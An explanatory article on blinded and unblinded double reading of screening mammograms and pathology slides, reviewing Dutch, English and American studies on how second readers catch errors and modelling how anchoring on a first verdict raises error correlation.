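# Blinded and unblinded double reading in radiology and pathology, and what it implies for second opinions from AI

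## What is double reading, and what does it mean to blind the second reader?

In double reading, two specialists judge the same medical image or tissue sample, such as two radiologists reading one mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) or two pathologists reading one slide of tissue. The second reading is blinded if the second specialist cannot see the first one's verdict before giving their own, and unblinded if they can. Most of the evidence on how blinding affects the results comes from breast cancer screening, because European programmes routinely have two readers judge each mammogram and record both verdicts. AI systems now read mammograms too, and a programme that adds one must decide whether either the radiologist or the AI is given the other's verdict before judging the image.

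### From mammogram to biopsy

According to Gommers's *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), the Dutch programme works much like others in Europe. It invites women aged 50 to 75 and aims to screen them every two years, although the pandemic and a shortage of radiographers had lengthened the average interval to 28 months by 2024. A radiographer X-rays each breast from two angles, because overlapping tissue in a single flat image can hide a lesion or look like one. Within a day or two, two radiologists look at the images separately and compare them with the woman's earlier mammograms when possible.

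The two radiologists decide only whether the woman should come back for further tests, which British programmes call recall and Dutch papers often call referral. They do not make a diagnosis at this stage. Each radiologist gives each breast a category on BI-RADS, a reporting scale from the American College of Radiology. Categories 1 (negative) and 2 (a benign finding) mean that she waits for the next screening round. Categories 0 (not enough information), 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) mean recall.

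When the two radiologists disagree about whether to recall a patient, the case is called a discordant reading. In the Netherlands, one of them looks again and either chooses further tests or brings in a third radiologist. In England, screening services use a third reader or a small panel, according to the national *Arbitration guidance*. Arbitration means that a third reader decides the case, and consensus means that the two readers or a panel settle it by discussion.

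A woman who is recalled goes to a hospital for more images, often including ultrasound. If these confirm a suspicious abnormality, a doctor takes a biopsy, a small piece of the abnormal tissue, and sends it to a pathology laboratory. Only the laboratory's result establishes whether she has cancer.

Reading one digital mammogram takes an average of 33 to 48 seconds, according to the evidence document behind the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). Readers in England, who include specially trained radiographers as well as doctors, must each examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

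The United States has no organised national screening programme, and a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. American radiologists recall about 10% of the women they screen, compared with 2.3% in the Netherlands. Gommers attributes part of that gap to differences in screening practice and to fear of lawsuits over missed cancers, so the gap does not measure the effect of a second reader.

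### How to score a reading

A reader can make two kinds of error, missing a cancer or recalling a healthy woman. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and follows them until their next screen is due. The counts here are invented.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,580 | 9,600 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The 20 women with cancer in the second row have interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one. All the usual outcome measures come from these numbers. The last column below applies the same calculations to the counts that Gommers gives for the Netherlands. The Dutch programme screened 874,391 women in 2024, recalled 20,002 and found 6,303 cancers. Doctors there also diagnose roughly 2,200 cancers a year within two years of a negative screen.

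| Measure | Calculation | Invented programme | Netherlands, from the counts in Gommers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | recalled ÷ screened | 4% | 2.3% |
| Cancer detection rate | cancers found ÷ screened | 6 per 1,000 | 7.2 per 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value | cancers found ÷ recalled | 15% | 32% |
| Interval cancer rate | interval cancers ÷ screened | 2 per 1,000 | about 2.5 per 1,000 |
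| Sensitivity | cancers found ÷ all cancers | 75% | about 74% |
| Specificity | healthy and not recalled ÷ all healthy | 96.6% | about 98.4% |

Specificity always looks impressive in screening because nearly everyone is healthy. A fall of one percentage point would add about 99 false alarms in the invented programme, more than the total number of cancers.

No measure is much use alone, because a reader can find more cancers simply by recalling more women. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed eight Dutch radiologists through 106,093 screens and found that those who recalled more women tended to have higher sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.75. When a change in procedure raises sensitivity, the readers are probably reading better if the other measures hold steady, but they may only have become quicker to recall if the positive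 predictive value drops. Programmes therefore set limits on recall as well as targets for detection. Perry, Broeders and colleagues (2006), in *European guidelines for quality assurance in breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, accepted recall rates below 7% at a woman's first screen and below 5% at later ones, but preferred rates below 5% and 3% respectively.

Sensitivity also can't be calculated until the interval cancers have appeared, and its value depends on how long one waits for them. British programmes screen every three years and the Dutch aim for two, so identical reading would show lower sensitivity in Britain because more tumours have time to appear between screens. The Commission's panel lowered its rating of the certainty of its evidence partly because its three studies of accuracy had followed women for different periods of one, two and three years. Comparisons of sensitivity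 are therefore more reliable within one programme than between countries.

Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, either. Some tumours grow after the screen, and others are hidden by dense tissue. In the studies that Gommers reviews, experts looking back could see something on the earlier mammogram in 17% to 58% of interval cancers, and they classed 14% to 35% as missed. The ranges are wide because these judgements are subjective. Perry and colleagues tried to make the review less subjective with a blinding rule. Reviewers should first classify the earlier mammogram without the images from the time of diagnosis, and only then look at the two together, since faint signs may become apparent once they know where the tumour was.

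### How programmes hide the first verdict

In England, blinding is a setting in the software, as Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. When it is on, the second reader sees the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion, and so learns that a first reading exists but not what it was. The first reader chooses the setting, and the second reader can change it during the session. The second reader could also look for the first reader's opinion in the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues think this is rare given the pace of the work.

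Practice varied between English screening centres. Cooper and colleagues used records from a trial that enrolled women between 2012 and 2014. Of the 43 centres in their analysis, 14 blinded the second reader, 23 did not, and six had a mixture. Just over a third of the 1.1 million women had a blinded second reading. This variation makes the English data useful for studying blinding, but the data are harder to interpret because centres that chose to blind may differ from the others in other ways.

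Blinding is looser in Scotland, where the second reader starts out blinded but may choose to look at the first reader's assessment (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*). The system also shows who the first reader was, so a junior radiologist can find out that a senior colleague has already passed a case as normal. De Vries and colleagues could not tell from the records when a second reader had looked at the first assessment. If the case goes to arbitration, the third reader sees both earlier assessments, so the final decision is unblinded even if both earlier readings were fully blinded.

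From 2003 to 2006, the years that Duijm and colleagues studied, the Dutch programme still used film. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion but "aimed not to see it" before deciding. Duijm and colleagues explained that full blinding would have been too complex in daily practice, and conceded that knowing the first verdict might have influenced the second. They expected digital mammography to introduce blinded reading and an automatic record of each radiologist's score.

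In England, a "blinded" reading is one where a setting was on when the reader saved an opinion. An "unblinded" reader may have studied the first verdict or never looked at it. Comparing the two groups will therefore tend to understate the effect of seeing the first verdict.

In pathology, by contrast, the second reader usually knows the first diagnosis before looking at the slides. A pathologist who wants a second opinion sends the slides to a consultant, normally with the first report. Including the report makes sense because it contains the patient's history and a description of the specimen, and because the request is often about a particular point that the first pathologist found difficult. To blind the consultant, a laboratory would have to separate the clinical information from the diagnosis, whereas a screening programme only has to hide one entry on a screen.

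### "Independent" reading and "alliterative" error

The word "independent" causes confusion in this literature. Duijm and colleagues contrast blinded double reading with "independent or non-blinded double-reading", so their independent second reader can see the first verdict. De Vries and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense. They found that agreement between readers shifted with the readers' relative seniority, and concluded that the readings were not fully independent.

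Cooper and colleagues use "independent" in two senses in one paper. They write that two readers assessed each mammogram independently, meaning separately, although most of the second readers had the first verdict available. Elsewhere they describe an unblinded second reader as less likely to make "an independent judgement". The second sense is the one that bears on error, and it means a verdict formed without knowledge of the other reader's. A paper with "independent double reading" in its title may not be about such verdicts, so one has to check the methods to find out what the second reader could see.

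Blinding the second reader is supposed to prevent what radiologists call "alliterative error", a term Smith introduced in a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology. As Cooper and colleagues summarise the idea, one radiologist misses an abnormality, or makes too much of a harmless finding, and a later reader repeats the mistake. Smith proposed that this happens because the later reader looks at the earlier result before deciding, and then tends to adopt the same position. The later reader can even be the same person, returning to the image after looking at their own first report. Moving one's verdict towards one already seen is known more generally as anchoring.

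Smith's account also covers opinions from previous examinations, which can sway a reader just as a colleague's opinion from the same morning can. Hiding the colleague's verdict doesn't remove the influence of the older report. Cooper and colleagues also note that radiologists often cite alliterative error but have done little research on it.

### What official guidance says about blinding

In 2006 Perry and colleagues told European programmes that double reading "should be carried out independently", but their passage on double reading does not mention hiding the first reader's verdict. They published a summary of the same edition of the guidance in 2008. Cooper and colleagues say the earlier European guidance recommended blinding. Whether the 2006 passage did so depends on what "independently" means, and the people who were to follow the advice did not agree on its meaning.

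The Commission's 2019 document leaves the matter open more explicitly. It compares single reading with double reading of every kind, "independent or dependent, blinded or not". It suggests double reading, with consensus or arbitration for discordant cases, as a conditional recommendation based on moderate-certainty evidence. Blinding comes up again only in the research priorities, where the panel suggests formally blinding radiologists in studies to improve the quality of the evidence.

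The evidence explains some of this caution. The accuracy estimates came from only three studies, all from the era of film, and one was the unblinded Dutch study by Duijm and colleagues. The panel recorded that the readings in one study had been independent but without "true blinding", and judged that this would bias the result towards finding no difference. The European case for a second reader therefore rests partly on second readers who could see the first reader's verdict, and it may understate what blinded second readers would add.

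As of July 2026, the recommendations in the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* still favour double reading with consensus or arbitration and still do not mention blinding. A newer recommendation favours AI support for double reading, based on evidence of very low certainty, but does not specify whether radiologists should form a view before they see the AI's output.

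In England, the NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (last updated in September 2024) requires services to meet standards for recall rate, positive predictive value and interval cancers. It has no rule on blinding, and separate guidance covers how to read images. In 2023, de Vries and colleagues reported that British software still let second readers unblind themselves.

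## How many errors does a second reader catch?

A second reader of screening mammograms finds about eight cancers per 10,000 women that the first reader passed as normal. Two large series, one Dutch and one English, give nearly the same figure, although the programmes treated disagreements differently. Estimates for pathology vary far more, partly because auditors disagree on what counts as an error.

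### Blinded second readers in the Netherlands

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 consecutive digital screens taken in the south of the Netherlands between July 2013 and January 2015. Every second reading was blinded. All 13 radiologists were experienced, and each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year. The region recalled every woman whom either radiologist wanted to recall, with no arbitration, so subtracting the first reader's results from the total gives the second reader's contribution.

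| | First reader | Added by second reader | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |
| Positive predictive value | 21.0% | 13.4% | 19.7% |

The recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%, and the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000. Each extra cancer came with between six and seven extra false alarms, compared with fewer than four for each cancer the first reader found. Coolen and colleagues describe the positive predictive values of single and double reading as comparable, at 21.0% and 19.7%, but most of the recalls behind the 19.7% are the first reader's, so the middle column is a better guide to what the second reader adds. Of the extra women recalled, 69% needed more imaging but no biopsy, compared with 59% of the women the first reader recalled.

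In the same data, the first reader passed 250 women who had cancer or were diagnosed with it during the two years of follow-up, and the second reader caught about a third of these cases. The second reader caught 82, a supervising radiologist found six more among women whom only the radiographer had queried, and doctors diagnosed the other 162 as interval cancers during follow-up. The one-third figure is a rough estimate of the share of the first reader's misses that the second reader catches. It is a little too low because some interval cancers were invisible or absent on the day of the screen, and a little too high because it leaves out any cancer that both radiologists missed and that nobody noticed until the next screening round.

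The blinding was incomplete, because Dutch radiographers note whether they would recall the woman and both radiologists could see that note. Seeing it could have led the radiologists to agree more often than they would have if they had judged independently.

Coolen and colleagues suggest that a radiologist may read a mammogram differently when they know a colleague will also read it. A programme with single reading might therefore have found more or fewer cancers than the 616 found by the first reader.

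### English second readers, followed by arbitration

A much larger English study, *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2018), analysed a year of routine records for 805,206 women at 33 screening centres. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 detected cancers (8.9%). That is 7.8 per 10,000 women, compared with 8.3 in the Dutch series.

The close match is partly a coincidence. The longer interval between English screens leaves more cancers to find in each round, and many of the second readings there were unblinded. English centres also used arbitration, which changes the effect on recall completely:

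| Whose decision counts | Women recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Either reader | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Both readers, then arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

With arbitration, the programme recalled about 5,400 fewer women than the first reader alone would have, and still found cancers the first reader had missed. The 627 is a gross figure, however. Arbitrators turned down about 17,000 proposed recalls, and the count of detected cancers omits any cancers among those women, including ones the first reader had flagged.

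The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, a guide for centres auditing their own double reading, suggests a similar benchmark. Centres should expect one reader to detect and the other to miss about 10% of their cancers. At some centres the share is much lower. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, counted the cancers found through arbitration in Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire over two screening rounds, and reported 128 out of 3,516, or 3.6%.

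A low figure like this may mean that both readers miss little, or that the second reader is going along with the first. In the second case, the arbitration records would look reassuring, but the cancers both readers missed would turn up later as interval cancers.

### What the systematic reviews conclude

In *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening*, Dinnes, Moss and colleagues reviewed ten earlier cohort studies and concluded that double reading finds 3 to 11 more cancers per 10,000 women. Both large series fall within that range. The effect of double reading on recall depended on the programme's policy, and programmes that used consensus or arbitration found more cancers while recalling fewer women.

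The evidence review behind the European Commission's 2019 recommendation reached a similar estimate. Across seven cohort studies, double reading raised detection by 8%, or 37 more cancers per 100,000 screens. In three pooled accuracy studies, sensitivity was 83% with two readers and 75% with one, though the margins of error were wide and overlapped. The Commission estimated that double reading led to 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women in the accuracy studies, but about 4 more per 1,000 in the cohort comparisons. A single figure for false alarms would not mean much, because the review combined programmes that settled disagreements in different ways.

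The 2020 review *Double reading in breast cancer screening: considerations for policy-making* sorts studies by the version of double reading they used, on the grounds that the benefit depends on whether the radiologists are blinded to each other's decisions and on how the programme combines those decisions.

Some programmes gain very little from a second reader. Coolen and colleagues discuss Spanish studies by Posso and colleagues in which a second reader found roughly 0.4 more cancers per 1,000 screens, an increase that could have been due to chance. Posso and colleagues concluded that double reading was not worth its cost. The cost also varies between countries. A Dutch screen cost €66 in 2014, and radiologists accounted for less than a tenth of that, so dropping the second reader would have saved the Dutch programme little.

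Readers' experience explains part of the variation. Dinnes and colleagues thought the benefit could be greatest where readers are less experienced or have different strengths and weaknesses. The Commission's panel also saw more benefit, and less harm, in settings with many low-volume readers. Still, a second reader raised detection by 13% among the Dutch radiologists, who each read at least twice the English minimum.

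The hospital service in Tayside, Scotland, double-reads all its mammograms, including those of women who come in with symptoms. Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas (2024), in *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting*, compared two years in which different teams read the mammograms. Experienced readers disagreed on 36 of 4,654 mammograms, and following up those disagreements led to four cancer diagnoses. A less experienced team disagreed on 92 of 3,738, about three times as often.

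### Do the extra cancers matter?

The main objection to counting extra cancers is that some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would not have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She gains nothing from such a diagnosis and may go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry because of it. Nobody can tell which individual cancers are overdiagnosed, but the most likely are small, slow-growing ones and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct.

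Cancers that only the second reader finds tend to be smaller and less aggressive. In England, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. The invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm, and involved fewer lymph nodes. They also tended to be of lower grade, meaning that their cells looked less abnormal under the microscope. In the Dutch series, 59% of the second reader's invasive cancers had the lowest grade, against 40% of the first reader's. The cancers found through arbitration in Garnett's study were also more often small. This is to be expected, because the first reader rarely misses a large, obvious tumour.

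In a passage quoted by the trade publication Radiology Business, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues wrote that finding these cancers might catch important disease earlier but might also increase overdiagnosis. They said only follow-up data could show the balance between the two.

Averages hide the serious cases among the extra cancers, which is one reason to doubt that they are mostly harmless. Of the 61 invasive cancers that only the second Dutch reader found, nine had the highest grade, about the same proportion as among the first reader's. Eleven had spread to lymph nodes, and eight were larger than 20 mm.

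The other reason is that interval cancers were 22% less common with double reading in the three cohort studies that the Commission pooled (172 rather than 220 per 100,000 screens). Finding an overdiagnosed cancer cannot prevent an interval cancer, because an overdiagnosed cancer would never have caused symptoms. At least some of the extra cancers that second readers found would therefore have surfaced within a year or two.

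The size of that fall is less reliable than its direction. Taken literally, the Commission's figures mean that double reading prevents 48 interval cancers by finding 37 extra cancers, which is impossible. The two numbers come from different sets of studies, and both have wide margins of error. The plausible range for the fall is 11 to 79 per 100,000.

No study in the Commission's review measured deaths from breast cancer. Ten panel members voted to call the benefit of the extra detection small, and nine voted to call it moderate.

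### Audits in pathology

Pathology departments learn about their errors mostly from audits, in which a second pathologist reviews slides that a colleague has already diagnosed. The reviewer can normally see the first report, as in other pathology consultations.

In one of the largest audits, Johns Hopkins Hospital reviewed tissue from patients who had been diagnosed elsewhere and referred there for treatment. According to *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* (1999), the review changed the diagnosis in 86 of 6,171 cases (1.4%). Only changes with a major effect on treatment or prognosis counted, and most were between benign and malignant or between types of tumour. The rate varied widely by organ. It was 9.5% for the membranes that line the body's cavities, 5.1% for the female reproductive tract, 1.4% for the breast and zero for endocrine cases.

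Other departments review cases internally before treatment begins. *Improved quality of patient care through routine second review of histopathology specimens* (Kuijpers, Burger and colleagues, 2016) describes a Dutch laboratory where a second pathologist reads every specimen due for discussion at a meeting of the patient's doctors. The two readings had a major discordance in 60 of 6,796 specimens (0.9%) and a minor one in another 170 (2.5%). Nine in ten changes stayed within the same broad category, such as from one malignant diagnosis to another. Grading prostate cancer caused the most difficulty.

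*Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995) describes a department where, for six months, a second pathologist checked every diagnostic biopsy before the report went out. The checks found 32 major errors in 2,694 biopsies, or 1.2%. They took about four hours of pathologists' time a day and delayed the average biopsy report by less than two hours.

Some pathologists have argued for hiding the first diagnosis during audits. Renshaw, Pinnar and colleagues did so in *Blinded review as a method for quality improvement in surgical pathology* (2002). In *Interpretation of skin biopsies by general pathologists* (2003), Trotter and Bruecks called blinded review an unbiased method of detecting errors and applied it to 589 skin biopsies. The blinded reviewer disagreed with the original diagnosis in 38 of them (6.5%).

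Test cases are another way to measure error without a first report. *Review of diagnostic error in anatomical pathology* (Peck, Moffat and colleagues, 2018) used results from an external programme that sends pathologists cases with a set target diagnosis. Between 3% and 9% of the answers were seriously wrong, depending on the type of specimen.

| Source | What the pathologist read | What counted as an error | Rate |
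|---|---|---|---|
| *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology* | 6,171 referred cases | Change with a major effect on treatment or prognosis | 1.4% |
| Kuijpers and colleagues | 6,796 specimens due for team meetings | Major discordance | 0.9% |
| *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* | 2,694 biopsies before the final report | Error that could directly affect care | 1.2% |
| Trotter and Bruecks | 589 skin biopsies, blinded | Disagreement with the first diagnosis | 6.5% |
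| Peck and colleagues | External test cases | Major departure from the target diagnosis | 3% to 9% |

### Why the audit rates cannot be ranked

The studies in the table count different things, so the gap between their rates doesn't show that blinded reviewers catch several times as many errors. The Hopkins review changed 2.9% of its skin diagnoses, counting only changes that would have greatly altered treatment or prognosis. The blinded reviewer in Trotter and Bruecks disagreed with 6.5%, but that figure can include smaller disagreements too. Kuijpers and colleagues report a rate of 0.9% for major discordances alone and 3.4% for major and minor ones together, in the same cases.

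The measured error rate can depend more on how an error is defined than on anything the reviewer does. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* cites an audit of prostate biopsies from 3,251 patients that found 87 errors, of which only 15 would definitely have changed the patient's care. The error rate is 2.7% if all 87 count and 0.5% if only those 15 do. The same paper summarises a College of American Pathologists review of 116 studies. The median rate was 18.3% for all disagreements and 5.9% for major ones, but the studies used 81 different definitions of a major or significant disagreement.

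The mix of cases also affects the rate. *Improved cytodiagnostics and quality of patient care through double reading* reports major disagreement rates of 2% to 28% across studies of second opinions on tissue, and attributes most of the spread to which organ was examined. Audits also differ in who does the reviewing, and a general pathologist checking a colleague's work will object to different things than a specialist at a referral hospital.

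Comparisons within one department avoid some of these problems, but they are often small. The department in *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* had also reviewed 480 earlier cases and found eight major errors (1.7%), compared with 1.2% in its checks before reporting. Eight errors are too few to establish that the two rates differ.

Few studies directly compare kinds of review. Raouf Nakhleh, co-chair of the College's first guideline on diagnostic error, said the panel found only five such studies among more than 800 (quoted in Paxton, 2015). Those five compared review before the report with review after it.

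The College of American Pathologists updated the guideline in 2026. Its main recommendation, that pathologists should have procedures for reviewing cases, is based on 52 studies, 40 of them retrospective (Dintzis, Raab and colleagues, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction*, 2026). The College's teaching presentation on the update (2026) gives error rates from 0.1% to 10.0%, depending on the method of review and the type of case. It recommends an "independent reviewer" with at least as much expertise as the first pathologist, but does not specify whether the reviewer should know the first diagnosis.

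### Simulated second opinions on breast biopsies

Two American studies avoided these difficulties by giving many pathologists the same slides and comparing their diagnoses with a reference diagnosis agreed on by three experts. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, used 240 breast biopsies and 115 pathologists. Each pathologist read 60 cases alone and assigned each to one of four categories, from least to most serious: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), DCIS or invasive cancer.

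Elmore and colleagues then simulated second opinions on a computer, using every possible ordered trio of pathologists who had independently read the same slide, more than five million trios. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third pathologist's diagnosis was added and the majority diagnosis became final. If all three differed, the middle category became final.

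Elmore and colleagues found that second opinions on every case reduced the share of wrong diagnoses from 24.7% to 18.1%. They had deliberately filled the test with difficult cases, so these are not everyday error rates. Atypia, by far the hardest category, made up 30% of the set. Single pathologists got 52.2% of atypia cases wrong, and that error rate stayed above 34% under every second-opinion strategy they tested.

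The choice of cases for review made a large difference. About two thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. In the simulation, reviewing only those diagnoses lowered the error rate to 23.9%, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. The error rate for invasive cancer was already only 3.9%. Under this kind of policy, the second pathologist also never sees a cancer that the first one missed. Nakhleh told Paxton that up to 70% of errors of interpretation are lesions that the first pathologist missed.

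Leaving the choice to the first pathologist worked much better. When a case got a second opinion only if the first pathologist wanted one or the laboratory's policy required it, the error rate fell to 19.2%, which was most of the reduction achieved by reviewing every case. Pathologists evidently have some idea of which cases they might be getting wrong. But they didn't identify all of them, since second opinions also reduced errors in cases they had considered straightforward.

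The choice of pathologist also mattered. Pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week were wrong 21.5% of the time on their own, and 14.3% when other high-volume pathologists gave the second and third opinions.

### When most pathologists make the same mistake

Second opinions reduced errors much less for skin biopsies. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of simulation with 187 pathologists and 240 biopsies of moles and melanomas, in five classes from benign to thicker invasive melanoma. Second opinions on every case reduced the error rate from 47.9% to 44.8%.

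| Share of all diagnoses | Breast, one pathologist | Breast, with second opinions | Skin, one pathologist | Skin, with second opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too severe | 9.9% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Not severe enough | 14.8% | 12.1% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| All errors | 24.7% | 18.1% | 47.9% | 44.8% |

In skin pathology, second opinions halved the number of diagnoses that were too severe but left under-diagnosis unchanged. This is because a majority vote makes a mistake less likely when a minority of pathologists would make it, and more likely when most would. Suppose that 30% of pathologists would under-diagnose a particular mole. If three pathologists chosen at random vote on it, the majority will under-diagnose it 22% of the time. If 70% would under-diagnose it, the majority will do so 78% of the time.

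In the results for skin, single pathologists gave benign moles too severe a diagnosis 7.8% of the time, and second opinions cut this to 3.3%. Single pathologists gave moderately abnormal moles too mild a diagnosis 62.8% of the time. With second opinions the figure was 65.8%, a rise within the margin of error.

In the simulation, getting second opinions only on initial diagnoses of melanoma, including melanoma still confined to the top layer of skin, did not help either. Under-diagnosis rose from 41.6% to 44.8%. A reviewer who sees only severe diagnoses has many chances to lower one and few to raise one. Yet the pathologists reported that laboratory policy would require a second opinion for 40% to 48% of the cases they called melanoma, compared with about 10% of those they called benign.

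Using specialists reduced errors more than adding opinions did. General pathologists were wrong 52.8% of the time on their own and 50.1% of the time when other generalists gave the second and third opinions. When specialists in skin pathology gave those opinions instead, the error rate fell to 40.7%, and under-diagnosis fell from 46.7% to 37.4%. A specialist reading alone was wrong 40.5% of the time, so a hospital that could send the slide straight to a specialist would do as well with that one reading as with a generalist's reading plus up to two specialists' opinions.

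The under-diagnosis may not have been real. The three experts who set the reference diagnoses were also among the paper's authors. Piepkorn and colleagues themselves explain that features such as a mole's size, its symmetry and the abnormality of its cells vary continuously, with no objective cutoffs, so each pathologist has to decide how much abnormality is enough. If the experts set lower thresholds than most pathologists do, ordinary pathologists would seem to under-diagnose even if their patients came to no harm. The study did not follow patients, so it cannot rule this out. Whichever group is right, a second opinion from another ordinary pathologist will not change a threshold that most of them share.

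In practice, second opinions may help less than they did in either simulation. Piepkorn and colleagues note that their pathologists, unlike most real consultants, did not see the first diagnosis. Elmore's pathologists did not see it either. A consultant who tends to follow the first pathologist would correct fewer of that pathologist's individual mistakes, which were the kind that second opinions were good at removing. On the other hand, real pathologists can discuss a difficult case and order more tests, which neither simulation allowed for.

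## Why should it matter whether two readers judge independently?

A second reader can correct only the errors that the first reader makes and the second does not. The benefit of double reading therefore depends on how accurate each reader is and how often both err on the same cases. If the second reader relies on the first one's verdict, the two will make the same errors more often.

### How often both readers miss the same cancer

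Suppose each reader, working alone, misses a share m of the cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share m². In practice, a cancer that has escaped one reader is more likely than average to escape the other. The error correlation, r, measures this. It is 0 when one reader's misses are no guide to the other's, and 1 when the two miss exactly the same cancers. Then:

Share of cancers that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

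This example again has 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. Each reader misses a quarter of the cancers and wrongly recalls 4% of the 9,920 healthy women. The programme recalls every woman whom either reader would recall. The same formula, with 4% in place of m, gives the number of healthy women whom both readers would recall. The last column is the sum of the two readers' false recalls minus that overlap.

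| | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 20 | 397 |
| Two readers, r = 0 | 5 | 778 |
| Two readers, r = 0.4 | 11 | 625 |
| Two readers, r = 0.7 | 15.5 | 511 |
| Two readers, r = 1 | 20 | 397 |

If anchoring raises the correlation from 0.4 to 0.7, the programme misses 4.5 more cancers and recalls 114 fewer healthy women. A programme that tracked only its recall rate would therefore mistake anchoring for an improvement.

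The share of cancers that the second reader adds simplifies to m(1 − m)(1 − r). The extra false recalls shrink by the same factor, 1 − r. At a correlation of 0.4, the second reader contributes 60% of what a reader with unrelated errors would, and at 0.7 only 30%. Each extra cancer detected still comes with about 25 extra false recalls in this example, whatever the correlation. An anchored second reader is no worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but has less effect, as if the programme had double-read only some of the women. In practice, though, readers might follow a "normal" verdict more readily than a recall, and then the extra cancers and extra false recalls would not shrink by the same factor.

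A weaker second reader can help more than a stronger one if the weaker reader's mistakes differ from the first reader's. If the second reader missed half of all cancers, but those misses were unrelated to the first reader's, the pair together would miss 10 of the 80 cancers. Two equally good readers with a correlation of 0.7 would miss 15.5. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) made the same point in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* about software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. An algorithm that was especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others.

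### Which errors each decision rule exposes

The trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms depends on the rule for combining the two readers' verdicts. The next table compares three rules. Under the third, a third reader decides when the first two disagree. We assume that, among the women they disagree about, the third reader recalls two thirds of those with cancer and a fifth of those without.

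| Rule | Cancers missed, r = 0.4 | Cancers missed, r = 0.7 | False recalls, r = 0.4 | False recalls, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if either reader says so | 11 | 15.5 | 625 | 511 |
| Recall only if both say so | 29 | 24.5 | 168 | 283 |
| Third reader settles disagreements | 17 | 18.5 | 260 | 328 |

If either reader can trigger a recall, anchoring does harm when the second reader follows the first in missing a cancer. If both readers must agree to a recall, a second reader who follows the first one's recalls lets more false alarms through but blocks fewer correct recalls.

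Under arbitration, anchoring makes both missed cancers and false alarms more common. The third reader sees only the cases on which the first two disagree, so any mistake the first two share becomes final. Anchoring has this effect as long as the third reader settles more than half of the disagreements correctly, both among women with cancer and among healthy women. It also halves the number of cases going to arbitration, from 475 to 238, which would look like a gain in efficiency.

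In England, two recall verdicts usually lead straight to a recall, whereas in Sweden and Norway a consensus meeting reviews those cases too (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024, *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*). The meeting can catch a false alarm that both readers share. None of the three countries has a similar check for a cancer that both readers miss.

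### Hard cases and anchoring

Two readers' errors can be correlated even if neither knows what the other decided. Suppose that 60 of the 80 cancers are fairly plain and each reader misses 10% of them, while the other 20 are faint and each reader misses 70%. Each reader still misses 20 cancers in total. Within each group their misses are unrelated, yet both readers miss 10.4 cancers, about twice the 5 expected if their misses were independent across all 80. The correlation is 0.36, and it comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the two groups.

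Strigini and colleagues express the share of cancers that both readers miss as the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across cases, which measures how far the cases that are hard for one reader are also hard for the other. Blinding cannot reduce that covariance. In the extreme case, the tumour leaves no visible sign on the mammogram, and every reader will miss it.

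Hard cases already make two readers' judgments correlated, and anchoring on a colleague's decision adds to that correlation. Gommers uses signal detection theory to describe the decision to recall. The radiologist estimates how likely cancer is and recalls the woman if the estimate exceeds a threshold. That threshold could rise if the radiologist knows that a colleague decided against recall, and fall if the colleague wanted one.

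Anchoring is easier to calculate in a cruder model, where the second reader copies the first verdict in a share a of cases and judges the rest alone. If hard cases alone produce a correlation of r₀, copying raises it to r₀ + a(1 − r₀). For example, copying half the time raises a correlation of 0.4 to 0.7. The second reader's contribution is then proportional to (1 − r₀)(1 − a). Blinding can restore the part lost to copying but not the part lost to hard cases.

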